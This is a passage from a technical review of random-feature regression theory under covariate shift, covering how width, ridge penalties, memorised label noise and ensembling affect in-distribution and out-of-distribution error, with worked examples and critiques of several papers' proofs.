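Assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it looks. When n is only proportional to p, there are far too few examples to learn how the label depends on the approximately p²/2 products of two inputs. A random-feature model can then learn only the linear part of a target, and for a wide class of nonlinear targets the rest acts like extra label noise.

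### Directions that barely vary in training

Ordinary linear regression, with more examples than dimensions and no ridge penalty, already shows how such a shift does damage. Its expected test error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The error is entirely variance caused by label noise. As in Neal and colleagues' linear model, the noise distorts the fit most along directions in which the training inputs hardly varied. The fitted slope along direction $i$ has variance proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, and its contribution to the test error is that variance times $r_i$, the variance of the test inputs along the same direction.

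Suppose that half of the directions have a training variance of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, and take p = 100, n = 201 and σ² = 0.1. Without a shift every ratio $r_i/\lambda_i$ is 1 and the error is 0.1. Now swap the two variances at test time, so that the inputs vary strongly where they used to vary weakly. The total variance of the inputs has not changed, but the average ratio becomes

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.2}{1.8}+\frac{1.8}{0.2}\right)\approx 4.56,$$

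and the error rises to 0.456. Nearly all of it comes from the directions that were weak in training. A shift can also help. If the test variances are 1.98 and 0.02, the average ratio is 0.6 and the error falls to 0.06, because the test inputs concentrate where the model has learned most.

This motivates the paper's ranking of shifts. A shift is hard if the ratio $r_i/\lambda_i$ never increases from weak training directions to strong ones and the average test variance is at least as large as the average training variance. It is easy if the ratio never decreases and the average test variance is no larger than the average training variance. The swap is hard, with a ratio of 9 in the weak directions and 1/9 in the strong ones. To compare two shifts of the same training distribution, the paper applies the same criteria to the ratio of their test variances.

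In linear regression, a harder shift always means a larger error. The same holds for random-feature models if the overall scale of the inputs stays fixed, as it roughly does when practitioners standardise their data, and the label noise is not too large. With the scale fixed, the bias rises with the hardness of the shift even when the label noise is large.

### How the error depends on width

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that, with the scale held equal, the bias never rises as the width D grows, whatever the ridge penalty. If there is also no penalty and D is above n, the variance never rises with D, and the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift never widens, so a wider model loses no more from the shift than a narrower one. Their numerical results suggest that the variance also keeps falling with a small ridge penalty, although the proof does not cover that case.

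The formulas behind these statements are easier to read with a few abbreviations. Let c = p/n. Fit the best straight line to the activation function over inputs of the training scale, and let ω be the variance of what the line leaves over, divided by the square of its slope. A linear activation has ω = 0, and ReLU has ω ≈ 0.36 when the average input variance is 1. Then define

$$u_i=\frac{c}{c+x\lambda_i},\qquad A=\frac1p\sum_i\lambda_i u_i,\qquad A_*=\frac1p\sum_i r_i u_i,$$

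where x is the one positive number that satisfies x = 1/(ω + A). The quantity $u_i$ is the fraction of the true weight in direction i that the average model misses. It is close to 1 where the training inputs barely vary and close to 0 where they vary a lot.

Without a ridge penalty and with D greater than n, the errors are

$$E_{\text{ID}} = B + C + \frac{n}{D-n}\,(\sigma^2+A),$$

$$E_{\text{OOD}} = B_* + C_* + \frac{n}{D-n}\,(\sigma^2+A)\,\frac{\omega+A_*}{\omega+A}.$$

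The OOD bias $B_*$ is the average of $r_iu_i^2$. The term $C_*$ is the variance that remains in an infinitely wide model,

$$C_*=\frac{x\,(\sigma^2+B)}{c\,(\omega+B)}\cdot\frac1p\sum_i r_i\lambda_i u_i^2 .$$

B and C are the same expressions with $\lambda_i$ in place of $r_i$.

The width D appears in these two equations only through the factor n/(D−n). The equation for x contains c, ω and the training variances but not D, so the bias stops changing once D exceeds n. All further improvement from width comes from reducing one part of the variance, which averaging over seeds also reduces.

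The factor n/(D−n) is very large just above the interpolation threshold, D = n, where the model first has enough features to fit every training label. At the threshold, essentially only one set of output weights fits all the labels. These weights are usually very large and depend heavily on which random features the seed produced. Each additional feature makes it easier to fit the labels with small weights. Just below the threshold, the variance contains a matching factor, n/(n−D), so the error peaks at D = n. Earlier studies had found this peak and the decline beyond it on unshifted data.

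Even without a ridge penalty, the model is biased, whereas linear regression had no bias when n exceeded p. The bias comes from the nonlinear part of the activation. In an infinitely wide model, this part has exactly the effect of a ridge penalty of size ω in linear regression. It shrinks the fitted weights towards zero, most strongly in the directions with little training variance.

### A worked example with ReLU features

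In the earlier example, half the input directions have training variance 1.8, half have 0.2, and the shift swaps the two. With σ² = 0.1 as before, n = 2p, and ReLU features, solving for x gives 1.86. The average model misses 13% of the true weight in each strong direction and 57% in each weak one. The ID error is 0.09 + 0.27·n/(D−n), and the OOD error after the swap is 0.38 + 0.46·n/(D−n).

| Width D | n/(D−n) | ID error | OOD error | Difference | OOD ÷ ID |
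|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25n | 4 | 1.19 | 2.20 | 1.01 | 1.8 |
| 2n | 1 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| 5n | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 11n | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 4.1 |

The difference between the two errors shrinks from 1.01 to 0.29, and Tripuraneni and colleagues call wide models more robust in this sense. But the ratio of the two errors increases. A very wide model has about four times as much error after the shift as before it, compared with less than twice as much for a model just above the threshold. Whether width improves robustness in this example therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the difference or the ratio. For most purposes, it matters more that the wider model has lower error on the shifted data.

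Bias accounts for 0.30 of the remaining OOD error of 0.38, and more training data would reduce that bias. With four times as many examples (n = 8p), the average model misses only 20% of the weight in the weak directions, the OOD bias falls to 0.04, and the OOD error of an infinitely wide model falls from 0.38 to 0.08. Widening the network beyond a few times n gives no comparable reduction. In this model, when OOD error levels off as the network grows, it is better to collect more data, ideally with more variation in the weak directions, than to keep widening the network.

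### Why the two errors lie on a line

Both errors are a constant plus a multiple of n/(D−n). Solving the first equation for n/(D−n) and substituting the result into the second gives

$$E_{\text{OOD}} = E_0 + \frac{\omega+A_*}{\omega+A}\,E_{\text{ID}},$$

where $E_0$ does not depend on D. Models of every width above n therefore lie on one straight line. In the example the slope is 1.66, and one can check it against any two rows of the table. If this line is the baseline, a wider model has a lower OOD error but no effective robustness.

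The slope exceeds 1 when $A_*$ is larger than $A$. Both are averages of the missed fractions $u_i$, weighted by $r_i$ in $A_*$ and by $\lambda_i$ in $A$. A hard shift moves weight towards weak directions, where the missed fractions are large. This raises $A_*$ above $A$, so each point of ID improvement should bring more than a point of OOD improvement. An easy shift moves weight towards strong directions, which gives a slope below 1 and a smaller improvement OOD than ID.

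Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington compared this prediction with published accuracies of ImageNet classifiers in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter version of the work. The fitted slope was 1.37 on a greyscale version of ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on a selection of ImageNetV2 images whose labels most annotators agreed on. Both slopes differ from 1 in the predicted direction, but this is weak evidence for the theory. "Hard" and "easy" describe how the images were altered or selected, and nobody compared the covariances. The theory also concerns squared error in regression, whereas the plots show classification accuracy.

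A more serious mismatch is that the derivation varies only the width, holding n, p and the training distribution fixed. Changing n changes c and x, and therefore both the slope and $E_0$. In the worked example, quadrupling the training data lowers the slope from 1.66 to 1.34, so models trained on more data lie on a different line. But in Miller and colleagues' plots, real networks stayed on one line even when the amount of training data differed. The n/(D−n) term can explain why networks that differ only in width should line up, but not why networks trained on different amounts of data do too. Miller and colleagues' toy model, whose line does not depend on the training procedure, fits that result better.

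On some shifts, the rate at which two separately trained models disagree follows the same ID-OOD line as their error, so one can estimate OOD error from unlabelled data. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which this happens in random-feature regression in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*. Their experiments on Camelyon17 and on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet were consistent with the theory.

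### Where the results stop holding

Everything so far assumes that the test inputs have the same average variance as the training inputs. If the overall scale changes, the activation function can respond more or less steeply at test time than it did in training. Let ξ be the slope of its best-fitting line over the test inputs, divided by the corresponding slope over the training inputs. The average model then acts as if its learned weight in direction i were $\xi(1-u_i)\theta_i$, and the bias becomes

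$$\frac1p\sum_i r_i\big(1-\xi(1-u_i)\big)^2.$$

When ξ is at most 1, learning more of each weight always lowers the bias. When ξ is above 1, a well-trained model overshoots. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with the activation $z e^{-z^2}$, which is steepest near zero, and a shift that reduces the input variance from 1 to 0.25, giving ξ ≈ 2.83. A model that has learned only 35% of a weight is then right on average. One that has learned 90% effectively uses a weight two and a half times the true size, and does worse than a model that always predicts zero.

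A wider model can learn more of each weight, so its bias can rise. With a fixed ridge penalty of 0.1, the bias and the total error both increased with width under this shift, even for D well above n. The increase disappeared when the penalty was optimal for the shifted data. Without a penalty, the increase cannot occur once D exceeds n, because the missed fractions no longer depend on width. For ReLU, doubling an input doubles the output, so ξ is 1 at every scale and there is no overshoot.

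Many shifts cannot be ranked, because the definition requires the ratio of variances to move in one direction across the whole range of training variances. Tripuraneni and colleagues built an example with four kinds of direction, whose training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. One shift rearranges these variances into 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another into 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Which shift did more damage depended on the model's width and activation function.

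If a shift keeps the scale equal and the label noise is at most ω, the OOD error still lies between two fixed multiples of the ID error, whatever the width. The multiples can be computed from the ratios $r_i/\lambda_i$. These limits can be loose. For the swap of variances in the worked example, the multiples are 1 and 9, while the actual ratio of OOD to ID error in the table ranges from 1.8 to 4.1.

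Label noise larger than ω can reverse the ranking. In one calculation with four times as many dimensions as examples, the variance grew as the shift became easier. With σ² = 4, it grew fast enough to outweigh the falling bias, so the easier shift produced the larger error. An easy shift concentrates the test inputs along the strong directions, where the model has fitted the signal best but has also fitted some of the noise. Using the best ridge penalty for each shift restored the expected order.

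Below the interpolation threshold, the errors before and after the shift are not linearly related. A model with very few features predicts almost nothing, so its two errors are similar under an equal-scale shift, and as D grows towards n, plotting one error against the other gives a pronounced curve. Above the threshold, a small ridge penalty bends the line so slightly that Tripuraneni and colleagues had to plot the deviations separately to make them visible.

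### Choosing the ridge penalty without shifted data

A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the error peak at D = n on unshifted data. Under a shift, its effect depends on the data used to choose it. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared two choices numerically, with n = 2p, σ² = 1 and a training distribution in which a fifth of the directions had variance 4 and the rest 0.25. When they chose the penalty that minimised error on the shifted distribution, the OOD error never rose with width. When they chose it on the training distribution, the only one available to most practitioners, the OOD error under hard shifts still rose and fell as the model widened. This peak was no longer at D = n, which suggests that it has a different cause.

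The penalty chosen on training data was too weak for narrow models, and those below the threshold needed a much larger one under a hard shift. The gap between the best penalties for training and shifted data shrank with width, and for an infinitely wide model the two coincide exactly when the input scale is unchanged. The best total penalty, including the activation's contribution ω, then equals the noise variance σ² whatever the shift. This is a second advantage of width, separate from the n/(D−n) term, because the penalty tuned on ordinary data for a very wide random-feature model is still the best one after such a change in input covariance. If σ² is smaller than ω, as in the worked example, the activation already shrinks the weights too much and the best explicit penalty is negative.

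### Extensions to training time and finite width

The formulas describe a model at the end of training. In *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) followed the error during training by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They analyzed the combined error from batch noise, limited data and limited width. For linear regression, they recovered earlier results on OOD error and extended them to every stage of training. For random features, they analyzed only linear units, which have ω = 0 and so lack the built-in shrinkage of ReLU.

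*Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) examines how far a finite-width network departs from the average kernel for a given set of training inputs. The correction to the test error depends on how the random features covary between training and test inputs, so the training inputs alone are not enough to calculate it. This fits the earlier formulas, in which the coefficient of n/(D−n) depends on the test variances through $A_*$. The accuracy of the correction depends on the ridge penalty as well as the width, because a weak penalty can amplify small fluctuations in the kernel. A width that is large enough with one penalty may therefore be too small with another.

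*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies a different family of models, which split the input space into random cells as random forests do. It finds that more severe shifts require larger ensembles to reach the best possible rate of learning.

All of the random-feature results apply to models with frozen first-layer weights. Training those weights can change a network's features, and so the directions in which its hidden units vary, so the variances of the raw inputs may be a poor guide to what the network has learned. Tripuraneni and colleagues left trained features to future work, along with losses other than squared error.

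## Memorised label noise that does harm only after a shift

In Tripuraneni and colleagues' formulas, label noise is one of several sources of OOD error. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make it the main one. They study random-feature models that fit every noisy label exactly and still predict almost perfectly on new data like the training data. When the inputs shift, the memorised noise can cause errors. Widening the network or averaging several networks shrinks the same part of that error, which supports the idea that the two methods remove the same variance. However, the theory requires a far more extreme shift than its description suggests, and the accompanying simulations mostly test something else.

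### How memorised noise can be harmless

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly, yet its ID error approaches the best achievable value as the number of examples grows. Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2019 when this happens in linear regression. The inputs must vary a lot in a few strong directions and only a little in a very large number of weak ones. The model learns the true pattern mainly from the strong directions and stores most of the noise in the weak ones.

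A linear example shows how the storage works. Ignore the true pattern for now and suppose that there are n = 100 training inputs and a million weak directions, each with variance 0.0001. The label noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance σ² = 1. The input variances $\lambda_i$ add up to T = 100, so each input has a squared length of about 100. The dot product of two different inputs is typically around 0.1, which makes them almost perpendicular. The smallest weights that reproduce the noise are then close to

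$$w = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\,x_i .$$

At a training input $x_i$ this model predicts about $\varepsilon_i$, because $x_i\cdot x_i\approx T$ and the other terms nearly vanish. At a new input all 100 dot products are small, and the prediction has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{T^2} = 0.0001 .$$

So the model has memorised noise of variance 1, but only one ten-thousandth of that variance is added to its test error. The k strong directions also add about σ²k/n, as in ordinary regression. Overfitting is benign when both contributions tend to zero.

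In a wide ReLU model, the activation's built-in ridge penalty, here ωT, or about 0.36T, also absorbs noise. Hao and colleagues prove an upper bound on these models' excess ID error, the amount by which the ID error exceeds the optimum. Every term in the bound tends to zero as n grows, but one falls only as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving that term takes 256 times as much data. The actual error may fall faster than the bound.

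### A displacement along the weak directions

Hao and colleagues model a shift as a random displacement δ added to each test input x. The displacement does not depend on x or on the label noise. This is a covariate shift because the labelling rule g stays the same, so the correct label becomes g(x + δ). They give the example of predicting men's weight from their height, with training data from one country and test data from another where men are taller. For simplicity, their proofs assume that the displacement averages zero, so they do not strictly cover a general increase in height.

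In the linear example, let δ have variance α in every weak direction. The stored noise then adds $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the error, and $\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\sigma^2 n/T = 1$. If α = 0.0001, the displacement varies as much as the inputs do, and the added error is only 0.0001. The added error is as large as the label noise only when α reaches 1. Each weak coordinate then typically moves 100 times as far as it varied in training, and the displacement's squared length is about 10,000 times that of the input.

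Hao and colleagues describe their displacement as comparable to the input, but they compare only the largest variances. Among the weak directions, the largest displacement variance may be at most τ times the largest input variance, where τ is a constant. The displacement can therefore vary in every weak direction up to τ times as much as the input does in the strongest of them. The harmful displacement in their proof has variance τT/n in every weak direction, so its total variance is roughly τp/n times that of the inputs. The theorem also requires $n\le p^{1/4}$, so with 100 examples, p must be at least 100 million and p/n at least a million.

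For one of the paper's two example distributions, this displacement exceeds the paper's limit. In that example, one direction has variance 1 and all the others have nearly equal variances of order $n^{-4.2}$. The limit keeps the displacement variances in the weak directions equally small, so the error from stored noise vanishes as n grows. The proof instead uses τT/n, which is of order $n^{-0.2}$, so the claimed lower bound on OOD error does not follow. The other example, with $\lambda_i=i^{-5/6}$ and $p=n^5$, does not have this problem because its variances decline gradually, which leaves the strongest weak direction with a variance near T/n.

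The paper also offers some evidence from real images. Hao and colleagues passed photographs, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings from the DomainNet dataset through a pretrained ResNet-18. For each kind of image, they ranked the variances of the network's features along their principal directions, then divided each by the variance of the same rank for photographs. The ratios ran from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. But each kind of image has its own principal directions, so the ratios do not show whether drawings vary more along directions in which photographs vary little, as the theory requires. Also, an independent displacement can only add variance, so the ratios well below 1 for quick drawings don't fit the model.

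### Which part of the error width removes

The proof contains a formula for the OOD error due to stored noise. Let $\alpha_i$ be the variance of the displacement in direction i. Leaving out constant factors in front of each term, the error is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{n}{D}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i}{T}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{strong}}\frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda_i}\;+\;\frac{n}{T^2}\sum_{\text{weak}}\lambda_i\alpha_i\right].$$

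Only the first term contains the width D. It arises because each random unit responds to movement along its own random weight vector. Training stores the noise by giving each unit an output weight, and the slope of the stored noise is a weighted sum of the D units' random weight vectors. Part of this sum points along the training inputs and is nearly the same for every seed. The rest points in directions that depend on the seed, and its squared length falls as 1/D because the contributions of many units largely cancel.

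This random part adds little error on ordinary inputs. If the displacement has the same variances as the inputs ($\alpha_i=\lambda_i$), the first term is n/D, which is tiny because the theorem assumes D ≥ p. The other two terms become k/n and $n\sum\lambda_i^2/T^2$, where the sum is over the weak directions, and both vanish whenever overfitting is benign. With $\alpha_i=\tau T/n$ in the weak directions, the first term grows to τp/D and the last to τq, where q is the weak directions' share of T, so the noise error no longer vanishes, however many examples the model has.

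Write G for the average squared slope of the true function, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2$. The theorems then place the excess OOD error E between two bounds,

$$c_1\,\tau\sigma^2\left(\frac pD+q\right)\;\le\;E\;\le\;c_2\,\tau\left[G+\sigma^2\left(\frac pD+1+q\right)\right],$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unspecified constants. The 1 in the upper bound comes from the strong directions. The formal assumption about those directions would make their contribution vanish, but the paper's discussion of the assumption allows a displacement n times as strong, and the stated bound matches the discussion.

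Under the paper's conditions, q tends to 1, and p/D is at most 1 because D is at least p. Widening the network therefore lowers the bracket in the lower bound by at most about half, from about 2 at D = p to about 1 as D grows without limit. The two bounds have different constants, so on their own they do not prove that the OOD error falls with width. According to its formula, the noise error does fall with width, because the first term is proportional to 1/D and the others do not depend on D.

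The slope term G concerns bias. A displacement δ changes the correct answer by roughly the slope of g times δ, and a model that has learned only part of the slope gets part of that change wrong. The upper bound covers the case where the model misses the whole change, whereas the lower bound leaves bias out. G is therefore an upper limit on this part of the error, and the theory does not establish the error's actual size. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' ridgeless model, increasing the width beyond D = n does not change the bias.

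The proof has another weakness: it treats the displacement as small. It replaces the change in the model's prediction with δ times the slope at the original input, and does not bound the resulting error. This approximation ignores the fact that ReLU units respond more strongly, on average, to longer inputs. It is most reliable for short displacements, which do little harm in this theory, and least reliable for the very long ones in the lower bound.

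### The gain from an ensemble

Hao and colleagues then average K models trained on the same data with independent random features. The random part of the stored noise differs between models, so averaging divides the first term of the noise formula, the p/D term, by K. The other two terms come from the shared training set and stay the same. The result has the form $b^2+v_{\text{data}}+v_{\text{seed}}/K$, where the p/D term is the seed variance.

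Let $R_K$ be the fraction by which the ensemble's excess OOD error is lower than the average of its members'. The paper's bound is

$$R_K\;\ge\;c_3\left(1-\frac1K\right)\frac{\sigma^2\,p/D}{G+\sigma^2\,(p/D+1+q)} .$$

The factor 1 − 1/K is the share of the seed variance that averaging removes. The fraction after it compares the seed variance with the upper bound on a single model's error. The size of the shift, τ, cancels out, so a larger shift raises the guaranteed gain in absolute terms but not as a percentage.

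The constant $c_3$ is unknown, but setting it to 1 shows how the gain from ensembling depends on width. If σ², G and q also equal 1 and D = p, averaging two models reduces error by 12.5% relative to a single model, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it by 25%. With D = 10p, an unlimited ensemble reduces error by only about 3%. As p/D goes to zero, models trained from different seeds memorise nearly the same noise, so averaging removes almost none of it.

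K models of width D reduce this part of the error as much as one model of width KD does, because both leave a term proportional to p/(KD). This agrees with Ruben and colleagues' finding about the total number of features.

### Simulations with almost no label noise

To check the theory, Hao and colleagues ran four simulations, combining two input distributions with two target functions, $\beta\cdot x$ and $\log(1+e^{\beta\cdot x})$, where β has length one. Each simulation used 40 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 40 input dimensions, and the loss was averaged over 500 repetitions at each width. The displacement had variance 4, while no input direction had a variance above 1. The OOD loss was large even where the ID loss was satisfactory. It fell as the models widened, and an average of two models had a lower OOD loss than either model alone. Averaging helped only marginally once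 the models were wide enough.

These results match the theory's predictions, but the simulations are far outside its assumptions. With 40 input dimensions, the condition $n\le p^{1/4}$ allows only two training examples, and 40 examples would require 2.56 million dimensions. Overfitting is not benign here either. In the first input distribution, one direction has variance 1 and the other 39 have variance 0.25, so $n\sum\lambda_i^2/T^2$ is about 1.2, when it should be close to zero.

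The second target function breaks another condition, which requires that some choice of output weights reproduce g almost exactly at every possible input. The paper's ReLU units have no offsets, so every model built from them predicts 0 at x = 0, but the target there is log 2, about 0.69.

Memorised label noise can hardly explain a large OOD loss in these simulations, because the noise was too small. Its standard deviation was 0.005, so σ² = 0.000025. With the constants from the proof, the formula for stored noise gives an error below 0.001 at D = 200. By comparison, the displacement changes the correct answer for the linear target by an amount with variance 4.

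Tripuraneni and colleagues' formulas suggest a likelier cause. In their model, the variance that width and averaging both reduce is proportional to σ² + A, where A reflects the true signal the model missed. With σ² this small, nearly all this variance would come from A. The simulations are good evidence that both methods lower OOD loss in small random-feature models, but they provide little evidence about memorised noise. Repeating them with σ² = 0 would settle whether missed signal is the cause, because the curves should hardly change if it is.

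### Perturbations aimed at the model

The displacement in this theory is random, which limits the damage it can do. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) consider an adversary who sees the model and the input and chooses the worst displacement of length at most $\rho$. In a linear model, the adversary moves the input along the learned weight vector $w$, which adds at least $\rho^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared error.

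In the example with a million weak directions, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is about 1 and inputs have length 10. An adversarial displacement of length 1 adds an error of at least 1, as large as the label noise. A random displacement of the same length, spread evenly over the weak directions, adds an error of about one millionth, because it almost never points along the stored noise.

Hao and Zhang prove that, as n grows, the ID error of such a model can tend to zero while its adversarial error grows without limit, even when the true function is insensitive to small perturbations. The result depends on noise, because without it the smallest weights that fit the data are a projection of the true weights and cannot be longer than them. A ridge penalty shortens the weights, but under further conditions on the data, any penalty strong enough to control the adversarial error makes the ID error shrink much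 more slowly. Hao and Zhang extend the first result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

The theorem in this work shows that wide networks which memorise noise become vulnerable to adversarial examples. It does not establish whether widening them further makes them more vulnerable, because its lower bound for two-layer networks depends on the number of examples, the noise and the input variances, but not on the width. Hao and colleagues cite the work for the broader claim that more overparameterisation makes adversarial vulnerability worse.

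The training method also matters. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed examples. Under moderate perturbations, these classifiers can reach near-optimal error on both ordinary and adversarial inputs despite fitting noisy labels. Hao and Zhang reconcile this with their own result by noting that Chen, Cao and Gu's result applies when the noise level is low.

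### Other shifts and later work

The theory does not cover shifts that change how labels relate to inputs. It keeps g fixed and assumes that one set of output weights is nearly right everywhere, which rules out a spurious feature that predicts the label only in training. Hao and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier analyses in which larger models rely more on such features, but those analyses concern a different kind of shift, so both conclusions can be true.

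Not every covariate shift makes the memorised noise harmful. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, prove that benign overfitting can survive a covariate shift in ridge regression if the covariance of the shifted inputs meets certain structural conditions. Their bounds recover known results for overparameterised models without a shift and for models with fewer parameters than examples under a shift. The noise formula likewise implies that the noise stays hidden when the displacement varies no more than the inputs in any direction.

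Tang and colleagues' 2025 conference paper studies linear models, which have no hidden layer to widen. Hao and colleagues had posted no revision of their March 2024 paper by August 2025, so its lower bound still had the gap and its simulations were still nearly noiseless.

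## Ensembles of random-feature models against one wide model

In Hao and colleagues' noise formula, K models of width D remove as much of the error as one model of width KD. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) compares the predictions themselves, for random-feature models with no ridge penalty and D greater than n. Its main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models gives exactly the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model. If that is right, the two are equally accurate under any distribution shift, because a shift only changes which inputs the models receive or which answers count as correct.

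The theorem is correct for Gaussian features. For other features, including ReLU, the equality is only approximate, and the proof contains a mistake. With a finite number of features, one wide model uses them better than an ensemble of narrow ones.

### Why many narrow fits average to one wide fit

Fix the training set and take any new input x. Unit j responds to x with $\varphi_j(x)$ and to the training inputs with $\varphi_j(x_1),\dots,\varphi_j(x_n)$. These responses are correlated across random units, so a unit's responses to the training inputs help to predict its response to x. Let $a_i(x)$ be the coefficients of the best linear prediction and $e_j(x)$ the remainder:

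$$\varphi_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(x)\,\varphi_j(x_i)+e_j(x).$$

The coefficients depend only on the average behaviour of the units, so they are the same for every seed. Now multiply by the trained output weights $w_j$ and add up over the units. A ridgeless model with D > n fits every label exactly, so $\sum_j w_j\varphi_j(x_i)=y_i$, and the prediction becomes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(x)\,y_i+\sum_{j=1}^{D}w_j\,e_j(x).$$

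Once the training set is fixed, the first sum is not random and equals the prediction $f_\infty(x)$ of the infinitely wide model. All the differences between seeds are in the second sum, and the theorem holds if that sum averages to zero.

It does for Gaussian features, where a unit's responses to any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The remainder $e_j(x)$ is then independent of the unit's responses to the training inputs. Training sets the weights $w_j$ using only those responses and the labels, so the weights cannot depend on whether a remainder is positive or negative. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues had already proved the Gaussian case with a similar argument in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020).

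### The mistake in the general proof

The responses of ReLU units are not Gaussian, so the remainder can depend on the training responses even though it is uncorrelated with them. Dern and colleagues try to show that zero correlation is enough. They write the second sum as a sum of products $e_j(x)\varphi_j(x_i)$, each divided by a positive number that depends on the same unit's training responses. The products average to zero before the division, and Dern and colleagues conclude that they still do afterwards. This does not follow, because the division can shrink the negative products more than the positive ones.

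A small example shows the failure. Take one training input with label 1 and models with two units. Each unit responds to the training input with 1 or 2, with equal probability, and always responds to x with 1. If the two training responses are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the smallest weights that fit the label predict

$$f(x)=\frac{u_1+u_2}{u_1^2+u_2^2}.$$

This fraction is 1 when both responses are 1, 0.6 when they differ and 0.5 when both are 2, so an infinite ensemble predicts 0.675. An infinitely wide model replaces the numerator and denominator with their averages, 1.5 and 2.5 per unit, and predicts 0.6. The example satisfies every condition the proof uses.

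The gap is small for wide models, and in this example it falls to about 0.0005 with 200 units. For ReLU units with normally distributed weights, one training input and a new input perpendicular to it, a series expansion gives a relative gap of about 2/D, or 1% for D = 200. The squared gap falls as 1/D², whereas the seed variance falls only as 1/D, so the gap has little effect on the test error at large widths.

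The paper's simulations agree with this. Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 ReLU models with 200 features each, trained on six points, and saw no difference from the infinitely wide model. They did see a difference when they trained on 15 points, many of them very close together, and with ReLU features generally when D was close to n. They attribute these discrepancies to numerical instability. That may well be the main cause, since the calculation inverts nearly singular matrices, but an exact calculation would also leave some gap.

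### The same features, split or pooled

Real ensembles are finite, so the practical choice is between K models of width D and one model that uses all KD features. Dern and colleagues say that the difference between them becomes negligible as D grows. The formal theorem in their appendix bounds the mean squared difference between the predictions, with high probability, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}\;+\;O\!\left(\frac1D\right),$$

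where δ is part of the permitted probability of failure. The number $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide model's kernel matrix on the training inputs, or 1 if that is smaller. Only the second term shrinks with width. With δ = 0.05 the first is at least 1.9, which is no use for labels of ordinary size, however wide the models are. The proof loses the dependence on D in its last step, where it treats the squared length of the trained weights as an arbitrary bounded random number. In fact this length settles down as the number of features grows.

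An earlier step of the same proof gives a much better result for Gaussian features. Dividing each of the K members' weights by K and joining them end to end gives one set of KD output weights that fits all the labels. The wide model uses the set with the smallest length among all those that fit the labels. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between the two sets of weights equals the difference between their squared lengths.

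The paper also derives the seed variance of one Gaussian-feature model at an input x,

$$v_{\text{seed}}(x)=\frac{s^2(x)\,Q}{D-n-1}.$$

Here s²(x) is the variance of the remainder $e_j(x)$. It is zero at the training inputs and usually larger at inputs unlike them. The number Q depends only on the training set, and it is large when similar inputs have very different labels. Averaging divides this variance by K, while pooling replaces D by KD. Combining the formula with the Pythagorean step gives the expected squared difference between the ensemble and the wide model built from the same features:

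$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{ens}}-f_{\text{wide}})^2\big]=s^2(x)\,Q\left[\frac{1}{K(D-n-1)}-\frac{1}{KD-n-1}\right].$$

For large D this falls as 1/D², so the ensemble and the wide model approach each other faster than either approaches $f_\infty$. The bracket is never negative, so the wide model has the lower variance. Because the two methods have the same average prediction at x, the wide model also has lower expected squared error at every input, or equal error where s²(x) is zero. This ranking holds under any distribution shift, including one that changes the correct labels.

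### Four small models and one large one

The variance formula can be connected to the term n/(D−n) in Tripuraneni and colleagues' error formulas. As n, p and D grow together, the average of s²(x) over the test inputs becomes proportional to $\omega+A_*$, and Q/n becomes proportional to $(\sigma^2+A)/(\omega+A)$. Their product, multiplied by n/(D−n), is exactly the width-dependent part of the OOD error. That part is therefore entirely seed variance, and an ensemble of K models divides it by K. This is an inference from the two sets of formulas, and it holds in the limit where the random features behave like Gaussian ones.

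K models of width D then leave a width term of

$$\frac{n}{K(D-n)},\qquad\text{and one model of width } KD \text{ leaves}\qquad \frac{n}{KD-n}.$$

The table evaluates both for n = 100 and K = 4. The last two columns apply them to the earlier ReLU example, with p = 50 and σ² = 0.1, where the strong and weak input directions swap variances at test time.

| Models | Total features | Width term | ID error | OOD error |
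|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of width 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Four of width 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| One of width 800 | 800 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| One of width 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
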